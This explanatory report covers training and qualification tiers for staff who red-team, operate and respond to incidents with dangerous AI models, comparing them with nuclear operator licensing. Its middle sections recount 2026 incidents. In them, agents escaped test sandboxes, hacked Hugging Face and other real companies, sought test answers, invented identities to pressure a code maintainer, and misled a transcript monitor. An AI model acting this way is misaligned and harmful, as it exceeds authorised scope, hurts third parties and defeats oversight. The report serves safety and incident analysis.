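# Qualification tiers and training standards for staff working on high-risk AI systems

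## The jobs, the terms, and why some failures go unnoticed

Qualification tiers are levels of competence that determine what a person may do alone, under supervision, or not at all. Training standards set out what someone must learn and demonstrate to reach each level. Nuclear power plants, emergency services and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have sorted their staff this way for decades. AI developers now have a similar problem. Some of their employees attack, contain or run models that could help a stranger break into a computer network or make a weapon, and somebody has to decide which employees are competent to do this work.

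"High-risk" is used here in its ordinary sense, for any AI system that could do serious harm, either in use or during testing. The European Union's AI Act defines the term more narrowly, as AI systems for listed purposes, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A recruitment filter can be high-risk under the Act while a model that writes working cyberattacks is not, because the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models under separate rules.

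### Three kinds of work

Red teaming means attacking or probing a system to find its dangerous capabilities and weaknesses. Red teamers overlap with evaluators, who look for the same things with more structured tests. Suppose a developer gives a tester an unreleased model and ten working days to find out whether it can break into a common type of server. A plain request may get a refusal or a clumsy attempt. The tester then has to supply better tools, reword the request, break the problem into pieces and allow more tries. This is called elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do so that a test does not understate it. On the tenth day the tester writes a report, which the developer relies on when deciding whether to release the model.

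Incident responders step in when something has gone wrong, or seems to have. For example, an alert at two in the morning might show that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little human direction) is sending data to an address nobody recognises. The responder has a few minutes to decide whether to stop the run, which may waste expensive computing time, or watch a little longer to learn what the agent is doing. Either way, someone has to save the logs, change the passwords and call whoever owns the address.

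Operators run the dangerous models or the environments in which other people test them. Before a hacking test begins, an operator has to prove that the test network is sealed. The operator tries to reach the internet from inside it, searches files for working passwords, and checks that the simulated targets aren't real systems. A mistake in the setup can do real harm. In one of the test failures of 2026, a misconfiguration gave a Meta model internet access and the model hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

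### What a certificate does and does not give

Five words for permission and competence get mixed up in job advertisements and policy papers. The example of Ines, an invented red teamer at an AI laboratory, helps to keep them apart.

Ines passed a practical examination in penetration testing, which means breaking into computer systems with the owner's consent. This earned her a certification, a body's statement that a person has met a standard, usually by examination. Her employer's testing group holds an accreditation, which is a body's statement that an organisation has met a standard. An outsider can learn something about the group's procedures from the accreditation, but very little about Ines, who could be the group's weakest member.

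Her manager has also signed a form that lets her test one named model for cyberattack skills until the end of the month. This is an authorisation, which is permission from an employer or an authority for a named person to do a named task on a named system. It does not cover the laboratory's next model, or questions about pathogens on the same one. The laboratory also requires her to have completed an evaluation within the past six months, but Ines spent last year managing a budget. She lacks currency, the recent practice or retesting that keeps a qualification valid, so for now she works beside a colleague who has it.

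Ines does not hold a licence, meaning legal permission required to do the work, and it seems that nobody in her position does. As of mid-November 2026, no known law in any jurisdiction licenses individual staff at AI laboratories. However, the evidence is mostly American and does not rule out a provision in Chinese or European law, or in a state bill such as California's AB 1405 or SB 813.

The nearest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. It would require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced AI system, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But that approval would go to companies, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial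 Superintelligence Act*, describes prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals who violate or circumvent the bill's prohibitions. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the draft would also allow ten-year bans on individual employees working in the industry. Such a ban removes people after they have broken a rule, without examining them beforehand as a licence does.

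The bill is also not close to becoming law. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the president could veto a strong standalone AI bill, even after the November elections gave Democrats large majorities. Several state bills contain both "AI" and "licensed professional", which can mislead someone doing a quick search. The ones that the law firm Dechert lists in *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026) concern chatbots that act as lawyers, doctors or therapists. New York's S7263, for instance, would stop a chatbot from giving advice that only a licensed human may give. None of the listed bills addresses the competence of the people who test the chatbots.

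### What a tier has to settle

There is no licence to rely on, so a laboratory that wants to grade its staff has to define the tiers itself. To be usable, a tier must specify what a person may do, under whose supervision, and how bad their worst error could be.

The first two of these should depend on the last. A newcomer who runs a prepared set of test questions on a model that is already public can, at worst, lose an afternoon's work, and a colleague can quickly check the output. A tester who designs the probes for an unreleased model, and whose "nothing found" goes into the release decision without anybody repeating the work, can at worst contribute to the release of a model that helps thousands of people attack hospitals. The two may have the same job title and years of service. A tier should therefore apply to a person for a particular task. The same person might be in a high tier for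 cyberattack tests and the lowest tier for biology.

Errors differ in how likely they are to be noticed, as well as in severity, and a tier that ignores this will put supervision in the wrong place. An operator who leaves a network open may find out within hours if a model escapes, but if no model tries the gap, the mistake goes unnoticed. A responder who stops a harmless run will soon hear complaints from researchers, while one who dismisses a real intrusion as noise may never learn of it. Testers' errors are the most likely to go unnoticed.

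### The error that sends no signal

A tester can go wrong by reporting danger where there is none (a false alarm) or by reporting no danger where there is some (a miss).

False alarms tend to get corrected. The model's developers have every reason to dispute a finding that delays their release, so they rerun the test, fail to reproduce the result, and tell the tester what went wrong. A miss is a silent failure, meaning an error that produces no signal when someone makes it. A weak tester who misses a dangerous capability reports "no dangerous capability found", just as a good tester would for a safe model, and the people who receive that report are usually glad to have it. An outsider may find the capability in the released model months later, but by then the tester may have changed jobs, and everyone can say, perhaps rightly, that the outsider had better tools.

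A made-up example shows how little we can learn from a tester's track record. In it, each tester examines 100 models and, for simplicity, never raises a false alarm.

| Tester and batch of models | Dangerous models in the batch | Share the tester catches | Findings | Clean reports | Clean reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tester, riskier batch | 20 | 80% | 16 | 84 | 4 |
| Weak tester, riskier batch | 20 | 20% | 4 | 96 | 16 |
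| Strong tester, safer batch | 5 | 80% | 4 | 96 | 1 |

The weak tester with the riskier batch and the strong tester with the safer batch each filed four findings and 96 clean reports. Their files are identical, even though the weak tester let 16 dangerous models through and the strong tester let through one.

If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous and *s* is the share of dangerous models that the tester catches, the rate of findings is *p* × *s*. A manager who watches only that rate cannot work out either *p* or *s*. The chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*), which is about 17% for the weak tester and about 1% for the strong tester with the safer batch. A laboratory therefore needs *s* to judge how far to trust a clean report, and it cannot get *s* from the reports. A second team that tested the same models would recover part of the missing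 information, as long as the two teams did not share blind spots.

This asymmetry suggests a further problem. If complaints about false alarms are the only feedback testers get, they will learn to raise fewer alarms and will hold back some true ones. This is an inference, not a measured result.

### When experience teaches and when it doesn't

The usual response to doubts about competence is to assign someone with fifteen years in the job to the dangerous model, but whether this works depends on what those years could have taught them.

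Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, examined when expert intuition can be trusted. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in burning buildings without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuitive skill needs valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next, and long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care had both, and some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Experts who forecast distant political events lack valid cues, and after decades of study they forecast no better than newspaper readers.

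Red teamers get clear feedback on only part of their work. When an attack works, they usually know at once, because the program crashes or the model prints the forbidden recipe. Years of this feedback probably make them better at building attacks. But they get no feedback on their judgment that nothing is left to find. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and regard it as the rule among professionals. Their example is an auditor who is expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but may be much less good at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a red teamer could be brilliant at breaking models and no better than a beginner at knowing when to stop looking. Kahneman and Klein did not study AI testers, so this extends their argument, though only slightly.

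The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is plentiful, accurate and tied to the judgment that produced it, from "wicked" ones, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing and people learn the wrong lesson. His best-known example is a New York physician in the early twentieth century who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. The physician's predictions were always right because he was carrying the disease from one patient to the next on his hands.

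The tester's problem is missing feedback, which Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) analyze in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. They compare the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which the person applies the lesson. In one of their examples of a mismatch, a personnel manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test. The manager sees how the hired applicants perform but never sees how the rejected ones would have done, and so lacks the evidence most needed to check the test. Similarly, a red teamer learns about the dangers they found but not about most of the ones they missed.

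More years of experience do not reliably fill that gap. Hogarth and colleagues warn that when a mismatch is systematic, a larger sample might not help, and that it is unclear even in principle how a person should correct for missing observations. The same problem arises when someone has to make predictions beyond the range of past data, as any tester, however good, must do when testing a model more capable than all the previous ones. Hogarth and colleagues also discuss the "hot stove" effect, in which people drop an option after one bad result and so never find out that it would have given good results later. For example, a tester who was embarrassed by a false alarm about hidden sabotage in computer code might quietly stop looking for sabotage.

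Confidence and reputation, two other common ways of identifying experts, are no better. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He still felt certain after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Klein's branch of research relies heavily on reputation among colleagues, which works for fire captains because their colleagues can see how far the fire spread. A red teamer's colleagues see the findings but not what was missed, so someone who misses most of the problems can still build a reputation on a spectacular finding.

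Hogarth and colleagues propose deliberately building a kind environment. In an earlier experiment by Hogarth and Soyer, people watched simulated outcomes one after another and then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people typically get wrong. For red teamers, an examiner can plant a flaw in a system to see whether a tester finds it. Because the examiner knows the flaw is there, they can tell when a tester misses it, and a series of planted flaws makes a proficiency test from which a laboratory can begin to estimate *s*. However, solving probability problems is very different from attacking an AI model, and an estimate of *s* from planted flaws applies to real flaws only to the extent that the two are similar.

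## How AI laboratories staffed dangerous tests in 2026, and what went wrong

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking skill that were supposed to involve only simulated targets. Both companies then published long accounts of what went wrong, describing who set up the tests, who checked them, and what the staff on duty did when an alarm went off.

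### What the companies ask of the people who run the tests

In August OpenAI released a technical report with a plan of action covering network security, monitoring, incident response and alignment (training models to behave as their developers intend). The plan contains no course, examination or qualification for staff. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, also contain none.

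Both companies may still train and examine their testers, since a safety framework, job advertisement or internal course could set requirements that neither had reason to repeat in an incident report. But neither company included training or testing staff in its list of what it would do differently.

OpenAI's report is more specific about who decides. A Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff assesses what new models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then advises the company's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. A new protocol will name the teams that must join the response when a model misbehaves, and the people who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. Authority to stop a run doesn't show that a responder can recognise one that needs stopping. OpenAI acknowledges part of this difficulty, saying that recognising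 misbehaviour can take specialists from several teams.

Anthropic's rules for outside testers come closer to a standard for the work itself. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Before each evaluation, the testers verify that the environment has no internet access. They have the model look for a way out, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape, and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. They confirm that each challenge has a solution. They tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, and they monitor the run live.

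A competent operator would recognise most of this as a good checklist, but it doesn't specify who is qualified to carry it out. The escape attempt, for example, must take place under close human supervision, but the supervisor could be an expert in isolating software or a new hire.

### The open connection

The Anthropic incidents began with a fault that the checklist would probably have caught. Irregular, an outside company that builds evaluations, had supplied capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions to the model described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the connection until late July.

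The models therefore searched the real internet for their fictional targets. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers worldwide use. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In a third, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic says the models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

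Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the incidents at the time. The software library's automated security removed the package, but the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had detected nothing. OpenAI's announcement of its own incident on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records for anything similar, starting two days later. Anthropic found signs of internet access on the first day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

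The runs left plenty of time for live supervision to work. Each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to the longer assessment Anthropic published on 9 September. A person who looked in every few hours could have seen a model registering accounts on real websites. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

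The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, which the July search had missed. There were so many records that the search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent AI evaluator. The incident had happened about seven months earlier, in January, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally disabled its own target by giving it a duplicate network address, which made the task impossible. The model then tried eight times to end the exercise, failed, and attacked a stranger's machine. Irregular had built this evaluation too.

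The missed transcripts are a real case of a silent failure. In July Anthropic reported three incidents, and no one could have told from that number that there was a fourth. If METR's investigation had not required a fresh look at the records, the count might have stayed at three. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely. The new search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is only partly reassuring, because the staff who designed the search already knew what those four looked like, and an incident of a different kind might be harder to find.

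The same caution applies to evaluators outside the laboratories. In a security update at the end of August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's first search was also an initial scan. How reassuring METR's result is depends on how often such a scan would catch a real case, and METR did not report that rate in its brief notice.

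### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI built and ran the test environment itself, without a contractor. The tests came from ExploitGym, a collection of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sealed environments, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They exchanged notes through this service and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold answers to the tests.

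The table follows the dates in OpenAI's report. It lists what staff could see at each point and how they responded.

| Date in 2026 | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report describes no wider response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
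| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the known flaw |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders investigated and stopped the ExploitGym tests |
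| 20 July | Passwords in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI told Hugging Face of the link and began containment |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and were inside parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the agents to the intrusion until 20 July, 55 days after its staff first saw agents reach the internet without permission.

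Hugging Face handled the attack better than OpenAI did, although it had less information. It detected and contained the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced its part in the attack five days later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The table suggests that the failure to act was the more serious fault. On 27 June, the security tool alerted responders, who correctly worked out where the activity came from but misjudged what it meant. When the service crashed a week later, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know that the message board existed, although their own responders had identified it on 27 June.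 OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The shutdown also had a smaller gap. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. On 29 July they found another version of those models still running, with little traffic, and shut it down too. Operators need a complete list of running models to be sure they have stopped them all.

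A third organisation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had an incident in the same month. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber evaluation. The model's task was to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when the model's first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did not succeed. AISI reported the incident on 4 August, at most five weeks after the test.

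AISI had opened the network on purpose, so checking that it was sealed would not have helped. An operator supervising an open network needs to set clear limits for the model and watch it closely enough to stop it when it exceeds them. Someone who is excellent at sealing test networks could have no practice supervising open ones, which is a reason to qualify operators separately for the two jobs.

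### What training could have prevented

An operator can learn in an afternoon to test for an open connection and to hold the evaluation if there is one. But ignorance was probably not the main problem between Anthropic and Irregular, because two companies with capable engineers can each assume that the other has done the check. Anthropic lists several measures that either company could have taken, including validating every route to the internet carefully and reading transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Training would have helped only if one named person had also been responsible for running the test and signing for the result.

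Some mistakes in the design of the tests were equally basic. One was giving an invented target company the same name as a real one, which a quick search could have caught. Anthropic found that none of the prompts in its four incidents specified which systems were in scope. The prompts also stated that there was no internet access, rather than instructing the model not to use the internet. Such an instruction would have applied even if the statement was wrong.

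Some of the tasks OpenAI's testers used may also have had no solution. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks could be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Failure by every model so far doesn't prove that a task is impossible. Still, the figures suggest that agents looked for other routes mostly when the intended one didn't work, and a trained evaluator could have removed or fixed the doubtful tasks before the run.

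It is harder to say whether training would have changed the decision on 27 June. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, so the on-call staff had no earlier cases to learn from. On Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition, they had no basis for a reliable hunch. Long experience in ordinary computer security may even have misled them. The alert was for a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for possible ways in, and during a test of hacking skill this can look like a sign that the test is working. OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons, so this explanation is a guess.

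Practice on invented incidents could give responders some of the experience they lacked. It would be less demanding to require staff to halt any run that crossed a boundary until somebody could explain why. Staff noticed that agents were using a package service to talk to one another, and such a rule would have required them to stop the run then, without needing to foresee an attack on another company.

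Reviewers at Anthropic made a different kind of misjudgment. Models learn some of their skills by practising in artificial environments, and a faulty environment can teach a model to cheat. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments for people to review. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, leaving flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been. This error looks easier to correct through training than the one on 27 June, because somebody eventually found out which flags were right, so a manager can show reviewers the cases they wrongly cleared. But the reviewers were also overloaded, because Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and training can't give reviewers more time. Anthropic gives no error rate for its reviewers, so it is impossible to say how much of the problem was a lack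 of skill.

Investigators can also make mistakes. In July Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, largely because the models' written reasoning had described the targets as simulated. By September it had changed its mind, after rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer signs of a real target did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Incident analysts should likewise test a model's account of itself, even when it is plausible.

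Training could have helped OpenAI's staff limit the damage from the flaws in the package service, even though no course could have taught them about flaws that nobody had yet discovered. Many separate test runs shared one password for the service, which security engineers have long known is a bad idea, and OpenAI ended this only after the first break-in.

OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after it had closed the known flaw, reported it to the service's developer and rebuilt the system. Those steps would have been a reasonable response to a human intruder. But agents that had found one unknown flaw were likely to find another, and they did so within about a day. Although this is easier to see in hindsight, restarting a dangerous test after an unexplained success by the model is a good candidate for a decision that a laboratory should reserve for its most experienced people.

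### The case for better engineering

A reader of these accounts might reasonably conclude that staff qualifications are a distraction. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened had the environments been isolated as intended. A network that blocks all outside traffic by default does not depend on the judgment of staff who may be tired, and 481 million transcripts are too many for a team of people to read.

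The companies have some evidence for this view. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which examines the agents' written reasoning, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In a separate experiment, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour when tested on the incidents.

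These results come from the companies themselves and cover incidents that the monitors' designers had already studied, so they may not predict how a monitor will perform on a different kind of incident. This is a concern because one of Anthropic's own tests showed that a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor, and Anthropic's human analysts had accepted the same explanation in July.

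The events at OpenAI also count against relying on engineering alone. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July worked as intended by alerting staff to a problem, and staff then decided to let one run continue and to restart the others. A better monitor would have sent more warnings to the same people. At Anthropic, the reviewers who cleared flawed environments were also responding to alarms that had worked.

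Engineering should come first for containment, where blocking outside traffic by default does more than any staff certificate. The block leaves fewer decisions that depend on skill, but those that remain are often difficult. Someone has to confirm that the block is in place, decide whether an alarm is false, and approve the restart. A laboratory with a limited training budget would do well to spend it on the people who do these three jobs.

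### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI's main change to staff practice was to set time limits for handling alerts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of any worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If on-call staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a run automatically when nobody answers the page.

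Under the rule, responders need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. This should help offset the pressure that complaints about false alarms put on them. Following the rule doesn't take exceptional skill, but responders still have to know what would count as conclusive.

OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack on 25 July and cut the test environments off from the package service. It restarts work case by case, with restrictions on networks, instructions and monitoring.

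Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its internal cyber evaluations. During the pause, its engineers built a system that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. They also moved high-risk tests into stronger isolation. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. Outside evaluations resumed once the partners had adopted the new practices.

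Anthropic took two other measures before the incidents were discovered, so neither was a response to them. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It asked the owners of each environment to test and repair it, rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass the new review before returning to use. Staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments then in production. Also in the spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

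Anthropic describes no entry requirements for this work and no training for the engineers who moved. They may have needed little, since many product engineers know a good deal about security and reliability. But the outcome suggests that the number of staff is a poor measure of how well risks are covered. By Anthropic's own account, the spring effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The open connection had existed since at least January and stayed open while about 150 extra engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy, apparently because nobody was assigned to check it.

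California has since argued in court that OpenAI's changes were not enough. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If this is accurate, the weak point was again the delay between an alarm and a person's decision.

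No court has ruled on any of the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures Following Hugging Face Hack*. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The higher figure is the company's own count of incidents, not of successful attacks. Separately, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, says that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that the company chose not to disclose the incident until Reuters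 made it public. An employer or regulator who judged the competence of a laboratory's staff by its published incidents would therefore be relying on the company's own selection.

### Who may use a model without its safeguards

Laboratories also give people outside the company access to dangerous models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 under Project Glasswing, which gives selected technology companies and critical infrastructure providers a model to find and fix software flaws. Kumari reports that Anthropic limited access to trusted organisations because the model was so good at exploiting flaws as well as finding them. In June the US government imposed export controls on the successor, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored access for a limited group of approved American organisations.

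In this description, approval depends on who the organisation is and what it wants the model for. The description doesn't show whether Anthropic also assesses individual users' skill, which it may do through its contracts or application process. Checks on identity and purpose are meant to keep out people who intend harm, and they do little to stop a well-meaning user from leaving a network open or an overnight run unattended.

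Anthropic had chosen Irregular as a partner for its work on evaluations, and no one has suggested that Irregular meant any harm, but the connection stayed open for months. Approval of an organisation is, if anything, a weaker guide to its staff than the accreditation that Ines's testing group held, because an accrediting body at least measures the group against a published standard.

Anthropic says it is developing practices for organisations with access to Mythos 5, to accompany those for its outside testers. If they follow the same pattern, they will include sealing environments, setting limits for the model and monitoring it live. Each customer would then choose who does this work, including customers that have never run such a model.

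## Licensed operators at nuclear power plants

In the United States, almost nobody may work the controls of a commercial nuclear reactor without a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Ines, the red teamer, has no comparable licence and couldn't get one. The NRC examines each candidate, limits what the licence covers, and can revoke it. Operators already needed licences in the 1970s, but much of the present system dates from after 1979, when licensed operators misread what their reactor was doing.

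### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a pump supplying water to the steam generators failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Nothing was carrying heat away, so pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose until a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically (Marsh, *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, 2023). The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

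An indicator light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. They had learned never to let this tank fill, so they cut back the emergency cooling water while the reactor was losing water. About half the core melted. Marsh lists no deaths or injuries and a cost of $973 million.

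The Kemeny Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident, found that deficient training had left the staff unprepared and that their mistakes had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. According to Physics Today, the commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor but traced it to poor training, unclear procedures and a failure to learn from earlier incidents.

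One of those incidents had happened in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where a similar valve stuck open. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a former operator recalls that he could not believe the staff at Three Mile Island did not know about it. He also remembers that operators then learned to regard a core meltdown as impossible. This is one man's recollection, but it fits the commission's findings. The operators' licences were of little use in an accident their training had not prepared them for.

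The commission called for accredited training institutions for operators and their immediate supervisors. Within nine months of the accident, the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to promote safety and reliability, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. In 1985 INPO formed the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which reviews and accredits each company's training programmes for all key positions at its plants. American operators therefore complete industry-accredited training and hold a separate government licence.

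### From trainee to senior operator

The licensing rules are in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The figures below come from *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition, and were current in July 2026.

Suppose Dana joins a power company as a trainee. She may work the reactor's controls only under the direction and in the presence of a licensed operator. Before she can apply for a licence, she must carry out at least five significant control manipulations that change the reactor's power or the pace of its chain reaction, either at the plant or on a simulator that copies its control room. A physician examines her, and her employer certifies that she is fit, that she has completed the training, and that the company needs another operator. Unlike a candidate for a penetration testing certificate, she cannot get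 a licence on her own initiative.

Her written examination samples 14 subjects, ranging from reactor theory to emergency procedures. The employer may write, supervise and grade the exam, but the NRC must approve the questions beforehand and can take over all three tasks. The pass mark is probably 80%. Comanche Peak's *CPNPP Comments on Draft Revision 12 of NUREG-1021* quotes that figure from the previous edition of the NRC's examination standards. Under that edition, some operators seeking promotion could score below 80% on the operator part of the exam and still pass overall, although they might need extra training.

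Dana also takes a two-part operating test. In the plant walk-through, an examiner asks her to perform or explain individual tasks. In the simulator, she works with a crew while the examiners introduce faults, and she has to interpret the alarms, choose the right actions and follow procedures. The test draws on 13 kinds of task, including working as part of the control room team.

Deciding in advance what counts as failure is the hard part of grading a simulator test. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021) addresses this with "critical tasks", each of which needs an objective limit. Its example of a bad standard is "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi), start pump XYZ", because a candidate could wait until the pressure reached zero, start the pump and still comply. The examiners therefore have to agree beforehand how late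 an action can be before it counts as failed. They also record a significant deficiency if a candidate's avoidable error triggers the reactor's automatic protection.

The NRC reviews the test as well as the candidate. In a worked example in NUREG-1021, an employer submits 15 walk-through tasks and 33 simulator events, and the reviewers find seven of the 48 (14.6%) unsatisfactory.

If Dana fails, she can reapply after two months. She has to wait six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. Each time, her employer has to describe the additional training she has had. She may ask to be excused from a part she has already passed.

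If Dana passes, her licence lasts six years and covers only the plant and controls it names. It ends early if she leaves the company. To keep it active, she must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter in a post that requires the licence. If she falls short, she must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before she can work independently again. The rule is precise, but it measures time on the job, which is weak evidence of how well she would handle an emergency, because most shifts don't have one.

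The requalification programme covers emergencies and runs in continuous cycles of up to 24 months. Each cycle includes a comprehensive written examination, and operators take an operating test every year. The default programme lists 27 exercises, which operators practise if they apply to the plant's design. Twelve, including a loss of coolant, are repeated every year and the other 15 every two years. Operators can do the dangerous ones on a simulator. This gives them rapid feedback, which Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for intuitive skill and which normal operation rarely provides. Dana also has a medical examination every two years.

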